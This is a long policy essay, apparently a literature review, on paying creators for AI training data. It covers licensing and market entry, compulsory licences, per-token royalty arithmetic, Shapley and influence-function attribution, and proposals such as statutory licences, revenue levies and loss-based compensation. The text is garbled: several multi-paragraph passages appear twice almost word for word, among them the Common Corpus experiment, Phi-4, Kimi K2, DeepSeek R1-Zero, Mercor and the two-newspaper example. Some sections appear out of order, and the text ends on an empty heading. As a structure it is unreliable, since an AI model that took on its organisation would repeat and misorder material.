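*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2026), published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, gives a different reply. It treats data as an ordinary business expense, like a bakery's ovens. It counts a cost as a barrier to entry only if the cost keeps competitors out and leaves consumers worse off than a government remedy would. The paper argues that developers can scrape the web, use open datasets, buy from brokers or generate synthetic data, and that data owners want to sell to large and small customers alike. Specialised models may also need less data, provided it is the right data.

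Abbott and Marar's evidence is that many competitors have entered the market. By November 2024, seventeen laboratories had produced models better than GPT-4, which had been well ahead of the alternatives a little over a year earlier. By March 2024, investors had also backed independent developers, including Cohere with $435 million and Mistral with $553 million.

This is good evidence that data was not keeping capable developers out in 2024, but most of them had trained largely on material they didn't pay for, so we can't infer from their success how many would have managed if they had needed licences. A single licence on the scale of OpenAI's reported $250 million deal with News Corp would have taken more than half of what Cohere had raised, though the payments would have been spread over five years. Better rival models also did little to reduce OpenAI's share of users. In December 2025,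 ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both built on OpenAI's models, still had 73.9 percent of the chatbot market, down from 74.7 percent three months earlier. That suggests something other than data, such as habit or distribution, was protecting OpenAI's lead.

Barnett's reply is also in tension with this one. The plentiful supply of data that Abbott and Marar describe includes scraped material, some of which developers could not use under stronger copyright. Both replies can be right only if licensed data becomes cheap enough to replace that material.

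The entrenchment argument depends on licences being expensive compared with the other costs of entry. A $100 million bill would ruin a developer with $50 million to spend on computing, but a developer spending $5 billion might hardly notice it. A newcomer also cannot buy a licence at any price if the owner has sold exclusive rights to somebody else. Price and exclusivity matter little, though, if the newcomer can train an equally good model on free material, so the argument relies heavily on the fair use precedent. Without that precedent, a deal between OpenAI and a newspaper leaves a start-up free to scrape whatever it could reach before. Barnett's argument holds only if owners would sell widely and could not protect their data well enough without stronger copyright.

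### The compulsory access licence

García's proposal would mainly limit exclusivity. An owner could sell exclusive training rights, but only for a limited period, perhaps six months. After that, any developer willing to pay a rate set by law could get access to the material under a "compulsory access license", which the owner could not refuse. The rate could be set and regularly adjusted by an existing body such as the US Copyright Royalty Board, which already sets rates for some uses of music.

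García would set the legal rate somewhat worse than a deal the parties could reach in an efficient market, so that they would have a reason to negotiate their own. Lawyers call this a penalty default. A publisher that sold to several developers on ordinary terms would never trigger the licence. If it signed an exclusive deal in January, its archive would be open to everyone by July, so the buyer would get only a six-month head start and would presumably offer much less. Peukert goes further and would have a public authority set the price for all developers from the beginning. Walk suggested instead protecting start-ups from liability, at least until they had released a model or passed a threshold such as 100,000 queries a day. This would help start-ups enter the market, but contributors would receive no money from them.

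Abbott and Marar think that existing competition law can deal with exclusive contracts if they become a problem, and that forcing companies to share data would discourage them from creating it. García thinks competition cases are too slow, pointing out that the US government's case against Meta concerned acquisitions that regulators had cleared about a decade earlier.

Her licence would solve only part of the problem, however. If a publisher offered its archive to everyone for $100 million, only the largest companies would buy it, but the licence would not apply because the deal would not be exclusive. Regulators might also struggle to spot preferential terms in confidential contracts. García describes the licence as a fallback for when high costs or unequal power cause bargaining to fail, but the only trigger she specifies is exclusive dealing. As written, it would not have helped Ross,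 because Thomson Reuters could refuse to license its material without selling exclusive rights to anyone else.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that open datasets, such as the Common Crawl archive of web pages and the Protein Data Bank, compete with commercial ones. A seller of similar material can charge only for what its version adds.

Older public domain text is a weaker substitute than its volume suggests. For *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained a small model on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public domain and openly licensed writing. The model answered 3.6 percent of the questions on a test of facts correctly. GPT-2 models, which learned from about 10 billion tokens of ordinary web pages, answered 7.1 and 10.1 percent correctly, depending on their size. For only 601 of the 7,731 facts tested did the two names involved appear together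 more than ten times in the Common Corpus sample. To remedy this, the researchers trained another model on Wikipedia, which is also free. The sample was a small part of one collection, so the result doesn't show how well a frontier developer could do with all the free text in the world.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their training mixtures, so the best evidence on synthetic data comes from companies that release their models' weights. Microsoft reported that synthetic text made up about 40 percent of the training mixture for Phi-4, a small model it announced at the end of 2024, and that rewritten web pages made up another 15 percent. In 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot used a model to paraphrase factual text while preparing to train Kimi K2. A test model trained once on ten paraphrases of each passage answered about 29 percent of factual questions correctly, compared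 with 24 percent for one trained ten times on the original. Paraphrasing let Moonshot get more out of the same human writing, which was still the source of the facts.

On tasks with checkable answers, a model can even improve on the examples it started with. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, learned to reason by attempting problems and getting rewards for correct answers, with no human-written solutions to imitate at that stage. Its score on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. People had still written the problems, and the model DeepSeek started from had learned from trillions of tokens of mostly human text. But once a developer has such a model, mathematics publishers cannot hold up its progress by withholding textbooks.

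These methods work less well where nobody can easily check an answer or where the facts are new. A model can't work out from its own output who won yesterday's council election in Leicester. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas conclude that developers can replace some data with computing power, but still need varied real-world material for rare cases and unfamiliar fields. They also say that nobody has measured how much data computing power can replace. Developers commission some of the material they need from experts. Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with these experts, has annual revenue of about $450 million, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. That is two thirds of the disclosed total for all 73 deals in Jia and colleagues' collection, several of which run for years. Mercor's revenue includes its own cut, but the comparison suggests that developers pay substantial sums for new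 expert work and not for old web text.

Substitutes would also weaken sellers who bargained together. In the example of the two newspapers, the model scores 50 without either paper, 56 with one and 57 with both, and each point is worth $1 million to the developer. Suppose court records, press releases and paraphrases of the papers' articles raise the score without either paper to 55, while the score with both stays at 57. An agent negotiating for both papers could then get at most $2 million, down from $7 million.

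### Small contributions and large groups

Sag's claim that a single work adds about zero is probably right for most web text, but that doesn't mean all the works together add little.

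## The case that payment would change little

The arguments about bargaining and about entrenchment both assume that AI companies would pay sums large enough to matter. Sag (2025), a law professor at Emory University, doubts that most contributors would ever receive that much. In his ProMarket article, *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, he accepts that large owners can sell access to their archives. But he thinks licences can cover only a small fraction of what a frontier model learns from, and that one person's share of any payment would be close to nothing.

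### One book in 15 trillion tokens

When OpenAI licensed Condé Nast's magazines, the two companies could agree on a price for the whole collection in one negotiation. To license the same articles from their writers, OpenAI would have had to find and sign tens of thousands of people, each of whose work adds almost nothing to the model. Sag argues that the number of publishers like Condé Nast is limited, and that even together they own too little text. He and Peter Yu calculated that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. Even that much text from one newspaper would lack the variety a general model needs.

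Suppose AI companies paid $1 billion a year into a pool and divided it by token over a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. Each million tokens would earn about $67. A book of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, so its owner would get about $9 a year. An 800-word news article would earn 7 cents, and a 100-word Reddit post just under one cent. Sag estimates that the New York Times writes about 47 million tokens a year, which would earn it about $3,200. Google has reportedly agreed to pay the newspaper $100 million, which is far above this average price per token.

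The $1 billion figure is arbitrary, though it exceeds the disclosed total of all the public deals that Jia and colleagues found. A pool of $20 billion a year would pay about $180 a book, which most novelists would welcome but none could live on. Training corpora are also growing. Willison (2026) noted that Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, trained its first open model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Spread over a corpus that large, the $1 billion pool would pay about $3 a book.

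Sag also considers whether an organisation like ASCAP, which collects fees for American songwriters when others perform their music, could share out the money. ASCAP has data on which songs people play, but Sag argues that an equivalent for language models could not tell which works a model had used. It would therefore have to divide the pool equally among everyone with a claim, including everyone who ever posted on social media. ASCAP also pays nothing to songwriters who earn less than its minimum, which is $100 for a cheque and $1 for a bank deposit. Under the per-token split above, a forum user would need to have written about 11,000 words to earn a one-dollar deposit. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* reports that organisations in Sweden, the United States and Britain have announced collective licences for AI, but such licences remain rare in the EU. It also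 predicts that any single work in a vast training set would earn too little to matter much to its owner.

Sag's argument implies little change only while payment is voluntary. If the law required a licence for every work, he expects developers would lose access to most of the world's writing, because nobody manages the rights to it. This is his main reason for denying that licensing could replace fair use.

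### Why Anthropic paid $3,100 a book

The Anthropic settlement pays about 350 times as much per book as the $1 billion pool would. If AI companies paid the settlement's per-book rate for every 100,000 words of Llama 3's corpus, they would need about $350 billion in total.

Legal liability explains the difference. American copyright law lets a court award damages for each infringed work even if the owner doesn't prove a loss, usually from a minimum of $750 up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the judge weighed the payment against that $750 minimum, which is about a quarter of it, and against the risk that the authors would lose at trial. The judge did not weigh what a book had added to Claude. Each of the 482,460 titles gets an equal share regardless of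 length, while an unregistered book gets nothing even if Claude learned more from it. The authors also kept the right to sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025.

Negotiated prices are better evidence of what a willing buyer will pay. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists a deal in which the publisher HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author. That is hundreds of times the pool's $9. The gap shows how much the pool's result depends on spreading the money evenly over everything on the web, when a developer can pay $5,000 for a carefully edited book and nothing for a hotel review.

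### Are professional works few enough to license?

In *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, Stratton (2025), formerly a senior lawyer at the Association of American Publishers, thinks AI companies confuse licensing the whole internet with the much smaller task of licensing professional writers. The association has about 110 members, and a licence with one publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles, compared with about 190,000 in Books3, a pirated dataset that several developers reportedly used. In news, Stratton counts fifteen companies whose sites supplied between 10 and 13 percent of the web addresses in three training datasets. Dow Jones alone has negotiated AI agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers, which suggests that signing many small licences is tedious but possible.

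At HarperCollins's price, all of Books3 would cost $950 million, which a leading developer could afford. But those books contain about 25 billion tokens, or 0.17 percent of Llama 3's corpus. The three datasets behind the news figures are OpenAI's training set for GPT-2 and two imitations of it. All three started from links that Reddit users had shared, and people share a lot of news, so the figures probably overstate the share that fifteen companies could supply today.

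Stratton and Sag disagree less than their titles suggest. Stratton's argument doesn't cover blog posts, forum threads and customer reviews, and Sag agrees that the New York Times is worth paying for. Together, they describe a market in which AI companies pay publishers and some professional authors, while most pretraining text stays free. How much these payments would change a model depends on whether it learns more per token from professional writing than from other text.

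Stratton also quotes Meta telling the US Copyright Office that training data is "highly substitutable", meaning that a model works equally well with or without any particular piece. He uses this to show that a publisher who refused to sell would not harm developers. But the point also works against the publishers' side, because a buyer who can easily do without a seller has no reason to pay much.

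### What developers can use instead

Developers can rely less on data sellers by using free text, model-generated text, or tasks that a computer can grade. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe open datasets, such as the Common Crawl archive of web pages and the Protein Data Bank, as a competitive floor under the commercial market. A seller of similar material can charge only for what its version adds.

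Public domain text may be a weaker substitute than its volume suggests. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public domain and openly licensed writing. The model answered 3.6 percent of the questions on a test of facts correctly. GPT-2 models, which were trained on about 10 billion tokens of ordinary web pages, scored 7.1 and 10.1 percent, depending on their size. Only 601 of the 7,731 facts tested had their two names appear together more than ten times in the Common Corpus sample. The researchers responded by training another model on Wikipedia, which is also free. The sample was a small part of one collection, so the result doesn't show how well a frontier developer could do with all the free text in the world.

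OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their training mixtures, so the best evidence on synthetic data comes from companies that release their models' weights. Microsoft reported that the training mixture for Phi-4, a small model it announced at the end of 2024, was about 40 percent synthetic text and another 15 percent rewritten web pages. In 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot described using a model to paraphrase factual text for training Kimi K2. A test model trained once on ten paraphrases of each passage answered about 29 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 24 percent for one trained ten times on the original. Paraphrasing helped the model learn more facts from the same human writing, but the writing was still the source of those facts.

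On tasks with checkable answers, a model can even improve on the examples it started with. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, learned to reason by attempting problems and getting rewards for correct answers, with no human-written solutions to imitate at that stage. Its score on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. People had still written the problems, and the model DeepSeek started from had learned from trillions of tokens of mostly human text. But once a developer has such a model, a mathematics publisher can do little to slow its progress by withholding a textbook.

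These methods work less well where answers are hard to check or the facts are new. A model can't work out from its own output who won yesterday's council election in Leicester, for example. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas conclude that developers can replace some data with computing power, but still need varied real-world material for rare cases and unfamiliar fields. They also say that nobody has measured how much data can be replaced this way. Developers meet some of the need by commissioning data from experts. Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with experts, has annual revenue of about $450 million, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. That is two thirds of the disclosed total for all the deals Jia and colleagues collected, some of which run for years. The revenue includes Mercor's own cut, but it suggests that developers will pay substantial sums for new expert work, though not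 for most old web text.

Substitutes would also weaken sellers who bargained together. In the example of the two newspapers, the model scores 50 without either paper and 57 with both, and each point is worth $1 million to the developer. Suppose court records, press releases and paraphrases of the papers' articles raise the score without the papers to 55, while the score with both stays at 57. An agent negotiating for both papers could then get at most $2 million, down from $7 million.

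### Small contributions and large groups

Sag is probably right that a single work adds almost nothing in the case of most web text, but that doesn't mean all the works together add little.

Leave-one-out value is the drop in performance when a developer removes one contribution and retrains the model on the rest. Suppose a model scores 57, and removing either newspaper A or newspaper B alone lowers the score to 56. Each paper is then worth 1 point, for a total of 2. But together the papers raise the score by 7 points, so their leave-one-out values omit the 5 points that come from news in both papers.

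The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the whole gain among the contributors. If contributors are added to the training data one at a time, each one's share is the amount they raise the score, averaged over every possible order.

| | Points credited to A | Points credited to B |
|---|---|---|
| A added first, then B | 6 | 1 |
| B added first, then A | 1 | 6 |
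| Shapley value (average) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Leave-one-out value | 1 | 1 |

For n contributors, the general formula for contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every group that leaves out i, |S| is the number of contributors in the group, and v(S) is the gain from training on that group alone. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four properties that make the rule attractive. The shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and a contributor's values on separate tasks add up to its value on all of them.

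Each of ten interchangeable newspapers would get 0.7 points, even though removing any one would barely change the score. The Shapley value therefore credits a contribution even if the model could do without it, but it does not make the typical payment much bigger. If all 15 trillion tokens were equally useful, it would divide a $1 billion pool equally among them, and the novelist would get $9 again. Contributors would gain from the method only if it led somebody to pay for the whole group's value, or if their work was more useful than average.

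A developer has no reason to follow the rule voluntarily. Even if the two newspapers bargained together and split the gain evenly with the developer, they would get only $1.75 million each. They would each receive the $3.5 million implied by their Shapley values only if the developer handed over everything it gained from them.

A contributor could also manipulate the shares by selling a copy of its archive under another name. If A did this, there would be three contributors, and B would come first in only a third of the possible orders. B would earn 6 points in those orders and 1 in the rest, so its average would fall to about 2.7. A and its copy would together earn 4.3, up from 3.5, even though the copy adds nothing. People constantly copy and rewrite articles on the web, so whoever ran the scheme would have to work out which near-identical pages should count.

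*Market Design for AI* (2026) raises a different limitation, which is that these methods divide the value of an existing dataset and don't address what people will produce next. Two newspapers that each get 3.5 points for covering much the same council meetings have little reason to send one of the reporters somewhere else.

### Estimating influence without retraining

An exact Shapley calculation needs a result for every possible group of contributors, and each group would require a separate training run. Ten newspapers can form 1,024 groups, and thirty can form more than a billion. Researchers can instead sample some of the orders in which contributors could be added, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* did with 64 random orders and stand-in models. This might be practical for a few dozen large sources, but it is infeasible for every writer on the web. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) avoids retraining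 by using a second model to predict the values, but only for tasks such as classification, where the data comes with correct answers. For models that generate text or images, somebody would first have to decide what counts as a valuable output.

For individual documents, the usual approach is to estimate the leave-one-out effect with influence functions. Researchers choose an answer from the model and compute its gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on that answer. They then compute the gradient of a training document. If the two point in similar directions, learning from the document probably made the answer more likely. In symbols, the influence of document z on answer q is

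I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the model's error and ∇L its gradient. H, the Hessian, describes how the error curves as the weights change, which helps to predict where the weights would settle without the document. A full Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, far too many to store for a model with billions of them, so methods such as EK-FAC and TRAK approximate it and simpler ones ignore it. Another approach, In-Run Data Shapley, estimates each document's credit while training is under way, as *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) explains.

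The formula assumes that training has brought the weights to a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens with language models. Sindlinger and colleagues also point out that the leave-one-out effect is unstable, since retraining with different random choices can change it, and that it tends to miss the effects of groups. A better approximation would solve neither problem.

### How accurate the estimates are

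Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested the methods on made-up facts, so that only their own documents could explain a model's correct answer. One such fact was that a new function always returns a certain value. They checked how many of those documents each method ranked at the top. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK found about 90 percent of the documents and EK-FAC 70 percent. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found less than 10 percent and EK-FAC 45 percent. On a harder task with invented rules, no method that used gradients found more than 32 percent. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, because the invented material contained distinctive words.

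Fifty documents stating the same fact are a larger version of the two-newspaper case, and such repetition is normal on the web. But Yu and colleagues also partly fixed the standard methods' failure to find these documents. The methods average the evidence for a fact, which sits in a few words, with everything else in the document. They also give little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently, which often include the fact itself. Correcting both problems raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Yu and colleagues used a small model and added the invented facts after pretraining, so the correction may help less with a real corpus. Still, it dates from October 2026, and earlier failures may be a poor guide to what the methods can soon do.

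Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the sentences that taught a grammatical rule or a fact, then checked whether the methods could find those sentences. The high-scoring documents were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the rule or fact. They also cite an earlier test on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. A document can influence an answer without stating it, so some of these apparent misses may be correct. Even then, the royalty for a story could go to a page with similar phrasing instead of the reporter who broke it.

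Facts are the easy case for data attribution because researchers know which documents contain them. When a model writes a short story, its style, plot and vocabulary may come from thousands of places, and *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that there is no practical set of correct answers to compare against. The most direct way to check an attribution is to remove the documents and retrain the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of filtering or reweighting the data.

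Even a perfect estimate would depend on how influence is defined. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) scored each example by how far it moved the model's weights towards their final values. Across 18 versions of an open model, literature scored relatively well early in training, and science and technology scored better later. Near the end, 8 to 10 percent of the examples sampled for one model moved the weights slightly away from their final values. If royalties were based on this measure, a novelist's payment would depend partly on when the developer happened to use the novel, and some contributors might owe money.

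### Could attribution support royalties?

A royalty system needs amounts that both sides will accept, which is harder than finding useful training examples. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) speeds up attribution for image generators and presents this as a step towards compensation. But its fast method only learns to rank training examples by influence, so it could place one photographer first without showing whether she deserved 40 percent of the fee or 0.4 percent. Buyers and sellers would probably also argue over which attribution method to use. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) cautions that scores alone do not entitle anyone to compensation.

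*AME* (2026) extends the Shapley value to divide revenue among data providers, model developers, companies that adapt the models and people who write prompts. Its shares matched human judgments better than rival methods' shares did, which may help people accept them but doesn't establish what each party caused. In the example of the two newspapers, counting the developer as a third contributor gives it 4.3 of the 7 points and cuts each newspaper's share from 3.5 to 1.3, because the newspapers are worth nothing without a model to train.

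A payment scheme could rely less on tracing. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a creative-writing assistant whose owner pays a licence fee for all its training data, plus a small sum whenever a suggestion closely resembles a rare element of somebody's work, such as an unusual story arc. Software can detect resemblance more easily than influence, and counting only rare elements limits the number of claims. Writers whose work mainly taught the model ordinary English would get only a share of the licence fee. To divide that fee, a developer could estimate the value of large groups of sources by training small models with and without them, then split each group's money by a simple rule such as word count. This would be crude, but no cruder than paying the same amount for every book, as the Anthropic settlement does.

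*Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) proposes paying for access instead of influence, using software that would sit between AI companies and human-made content and log each use. This suits retrieval better than training, because a log of training use would show only that a developer had taken a copy. That is enough to charge a flat fee per work, but somebody would still have to set the fee.

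## The case for payment set by law

Some economists and policy groups think a public authority should set any flat fee that AI companies pay for each work. A law could make every developer pay on the same terms without anyone first having to find every writer. Under most of the proposals, though, contributors would lose the right to refuse the use of their work.

*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, makes a detailed economic case for payment set by law. It recommends a statutory licence, which would let every developer train on every work at a price that a public authority sets.

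Peukert supports payment because AI needs new work. A royalty can't increase the number of existing books, but it may persuade people to write more. Studies of stock-photo platforms, including one of Unsplash that Peukert co-wrote, suggest that people contribute about a fifth fewer images once a platform opens to AI. He therefore sees little economic reason to pay for past training and says a statutory licence could cover only future works, which might leave a novelist who has stopped writing with nothing.

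### How works become value

Peukert starts with a formula for how much users value AI:

A = σᵞ × D × μᵐ, where μ = F / (λD), up to a maximum of 1.

D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of it that developers may use. Each month a fraction λ of the stock becomes outdated, so people need to create λD new works to replace it. F is the number they actually create. The exponents γ and m determine how harmful it is to lose part of the stock or to create too few new works.

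Suppose there are 1,000 works and 15 go stale each month. If people create 15 new ones, μ is 1 and AI keeps its full value, so a sixteenth would add nothing. If they create only 12, μ is 0.8. With m at 0.5, the figure Peukert uses, A then falls by about 11 percent.

Total benefits fall faster than A. When AI becomes less useful, some people stop using it and the rest get less out of it, so the total depends on the square of A. An 11 percent fall in A reduces the total benefit to society by about 20 percent.

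### Who bears the cost

Under a royalty, AI companies pay creators a share r of their sales and pass much of the cost on. Users then pay

p = A(1 − κ) / (1 − κr),

where κ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with competition. Peukert sets κ at 0.988, so the price without a royalty is 1.2 percent of A. A 50 percent royalty raises it to about 2.4 percent. Users pay twice as much, and the companies keep about as much money as before. The price is still tiny next to what most users would be willing to pay, so use falls by only about 1 percent.

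A collecting organisation deducts its costs from the royalties and pays out the rest. The best royalty in the model is the smallest one that brings new work back to the replacement level. A lower royalty makes AI less valuable, while a higher one pays creators more at users' expense without improving the product. Setting the rate slightly too low does more damage than setting it slightly too high, so Peukert advises regulators to err on the high side.

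### Four policies compared

Peukert compares the statutory licence with three alternatives. A plain exception would let developers train on everything for free. An exception with opt-out, which resembles the EU's present rule, would let owners withdraw their works but would not require developers to pay anyone. In a licensing market, developers would need each owner's agreement and would negotiate the price.

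He filled in the model mostly with American figures.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users' valuation of AI (A) | 404 | Experiment on how much money people want for giving up AI |
| Competition (κ) | 0.988 | Chosen to give about $2.25 billion in US revenue |
| Fall in new work without payment | 21.4% | Uploads to Unsplash |
| Share of works going stale (λ) | 1.5% a month | Ageing of language models and scientific papers |
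| Sensitivity to new work (m) | 0.5 | Peukert's judgement |
| Penalty for missing works (γ) | 2.88 | Spread of subjects in LAION, an image dataset |
| Cost of new work | $1.64 a unit | Estimate for producing a song in 2011, adjusted for inflation |
| Collecting costs | 10% | Average of 19 European collecting organisations |

The results are in billions of dollars a year. Creators' gains are counted after subtracting the cost of the extra work. The two approximate figures follow from Peukert's equations.

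| Policy | Total benefit | Users' gain | Creators' gain | Collecting costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | 98.8 | 96.7 | 0.003 | 0.24 |
| Licensing market, equal bargaining power | 84.6 | 54.9 | 32.2 | 3.8 |
| Exception | 79.8 | about 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Exception with opt-out | 73.9 | about 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing market, best for creators | 63.6 | 25.0 | 43.0 | 5.0 |

The statutory licence produces a much larger total gain than the alternatives, but creators keep almost none of it. They receive about $2.2 billion and spend all but $3 million of it on producing the extra work. Peukert defends this as full compensation for creators. In the licensing market with equal bargaining power, creators would gain $32.2 billion, which helps explain why publishers prefer to negotiate.

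Peukert calls the best royalty "modest", but his figures imply that it takes about half of AI companies' sales. The share is this high because he puts those sales at only $2.25 billion before any royalty and the cost of the missing new work at $2.2 billion. With the $7 billion in industry revenue that he cites elsewhere in the study, the same equations give a royalty of about a quarter of sales, and the rate would keep falling as revenue grew.

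In the simulation's licensing market, equal bargaining power gives rightsholders about 97 percent of sales, and at that price Peukert's equation for participation has practically all of them signing up. The statutory licence's $14 billion advantage therefore comes entirely from lower prices, although missing works are a large part of his written case against licensing markets. In reality, few owners have sold licences, and the disclosed total for all the public deals that Jia and colleagues found is less than 6 percent of the $12 billion that OpenAI alone claimed in annual revenue. If nearly everyone signed up for a small royalty, a licensing market could do about as well as the statutory licence.

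### What would reverse the ranking

By Peukert's equations, a free exception works better than the statutory licence if m, AI's dependence on new work, is below about 0.06, because the missing work then hardly matters and the royalty mainly raises prices. Peukert had no direct measurement of m. He accepts that the right figure varies by field, and that literature and science go out of date far more slowly than news. Even with m at 0.5, the full loss would take years to appear, since only 1.5 percent of the stock goes out of date each month.

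The cost of new work is the weakest number in the model. Peukert takes a stock of about 404 units, of which 1.5 percent needs replacing. He multiplies that part by the 21.4 percent shortfall and then by $1.64 a unit, which gives a little over $2 billion. But the 404 comes from the experiment on giving up AI and the $1.64 from the music industry, and there is no reason to think one unit of the stock costs as much to make as one song. If new work cost ten times as much, a royalty large enough to pay for all of it would leave a total benefit of roughly $75 billion, which is less than under an exception.

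The ranking also depends on how strongly creators respond to money. Peukert acknowledges that exceptions or subsidies may work better where that response is weak, and that publishers often keep a large share of copyright income. If a publisher receives a royalty but pays its authors the same as before, the royalty does little to encourage new books.

Weak competition and high collecting costs are both reasons for a lower royalty, perhaps even zero. Peukert's value of 0.988 implies a very competitive market, which is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT and Copilot having almost three quarters of chatbot use. His figure for collecting costs covers 19 of the 163 organisations he identified, mainly large ones in western Europe that deal with music and photocopying. These organisations pay people who have registered with them, and paying millions of forum users would probably cost more per dollar.

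Peukert offers an online version of the model in which anyone can change these figures. This suits the model, which is more useful for understanding the trade-offs than for measuring them.

### Which works go missing

Peukert cites data on LAION showing that about 2% of rightsholders opted out, while only 0.07% opted in. Most of the withdrawn works belonged to a few large owners, such as stock-photo sites. A dataset that respects opt-outs might therefore lose many professional photographs but keep most people's holiday pictures. Selective licensing skews data the other way, towards the archives of large owners that have signed deals. A statutory licence avoids both problems because all works stay available.

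Peukert probably exaggerates the damage from missing works. With γ at 2.88, losing 2 percent of the stock lowers A by nearly 6 percent, and losing half lowers it by 86 percent. Yet he cites extensive evidence that extra data brings diminishing returns, which suggests that a random half of the web would have most of the value of the whole. The steep penalty makes more sense when the missing half contains nearly everything on certain subjects. The model gives the same result in both cases because it includes only the share of works available, not their content.

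This penalty is also why the opt-out does worse than a plain exception. Peukert assumes that owners who opt out receive nothing. But under EU law, a developer that still wants their works has to get permission, so an opt-out can lead to a paid licence.

The model also gives little indication of which new works a royalty would pay for. Peukert thinks European users may value AI more when it learns from European sources, and that royalties could help keep those sources going. Whether they would depends on how the authority divides the money. A fixed sum for each work would pay more to someone who uploads a thousand quick photographs than to someone who spends a year writing a novel in Latvian.

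The model also leaves out how AI behaves. In it, users care about price and usefulness, and creators care about income. If a group of nurses refused to license their writing to a company whose chatbot gave reckless medical advice, the model would count the lost data but not the benefit if the company improved the chatbot in response. And because the model treats competition as fixed, it can't show whether payment keeps new developers out.

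### A levy on AI services

Open Future, a European group that campaigns for shared digital resources, proposes a levy on the revenue of deployed AI services. Paul Keller sets out the proposal in the group's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026). Copyright law ties payment to the copying done during training, when nobody knows how much money a model will make. With a levy on revenue, regulators also would not need a list of every work in the training data.

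For an AI company, Keller's levy would be much like Peukert's royalty, since both take a share of sales. The main difference is who gets the money. Keller worries that copyright payments go mostly to large, organised owners, so he wants the levy to reach individual creators, volunteer projects, open-access archives, public broadcasters, libraries and museums as well. Part of it would pay for public AI infrastructure.

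In Peukert's model, money for public AI would count as a loss because it doesn't pay for new works. If 30 percent of the proceeds went to public AI, the royalty would have to rise from about 51 to about 61 percent of sales to support the same amount of creation. But a public computing centre that universities and small firms could use might do more to spread control of AI than another payment to publishers. Whoever runs the levy would have to choose between funding new works and spreading control, and every group on Keller's list would have a reason to lobby.

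### Paying for proven losses

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, would let companies train models without asking or paying creators in advance. If a creator later lost more than a certain amount because of a model, its provider would have to compensate her for the whole loss. Gans set out the idea in an October 2026 essay, "Permission to Learn", which *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) describes and criticises.

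An illustrator who would have earned $60,000 without AI but now earns $40,000 could claim the full $20,000 if the threshold were $15,000. A colleague who lost $14,000 would get nothing. Creators could still sue over outputs that copy their work, but they could no longer claim fixed damages for copies made for training, the kind of liability that pushed Anthropic into its settlement.

This plan does not require tracing a work's influence on a model, because payment depends on the creator's loss. But she would have to show what she would have earned without AI. Her income might have fallen because of a recession, a new competitor or three different image generators, and she would probably need an expert to separate their effects. If the expert charged $25,000, a $20,000 claim would not be worth making. Gans concedes that small creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed."

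The idea rests on a formal model from Gans (2026), *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, in which compensation after the fact can produce a better expected outcome than either full copyright or none. Gans assumes that developers and copyright holders cannot negotiate because there are too many works. As Brinsa points out, he also assumes that everyone can see each creator's loss once an AI model launches, so nobody has to pay for experts or give up a valid claim. The result doesn't show that Gans's plan would work better than a statutory licence, which can pay creators without proof of loss.

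Brinsa also objects that an American court could accept Gans's argument that training is fair use before Congress acts, and only Congress could create the new right to compensation. Gans has submitted a brief in the New York cases against OpenAI, and OpenAI has quoted it in its defence. If the court agreed with Gans and Congress did nothing, creators would lose their claim over training without getting the payment meant to replace it.

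### India's mandatory licence

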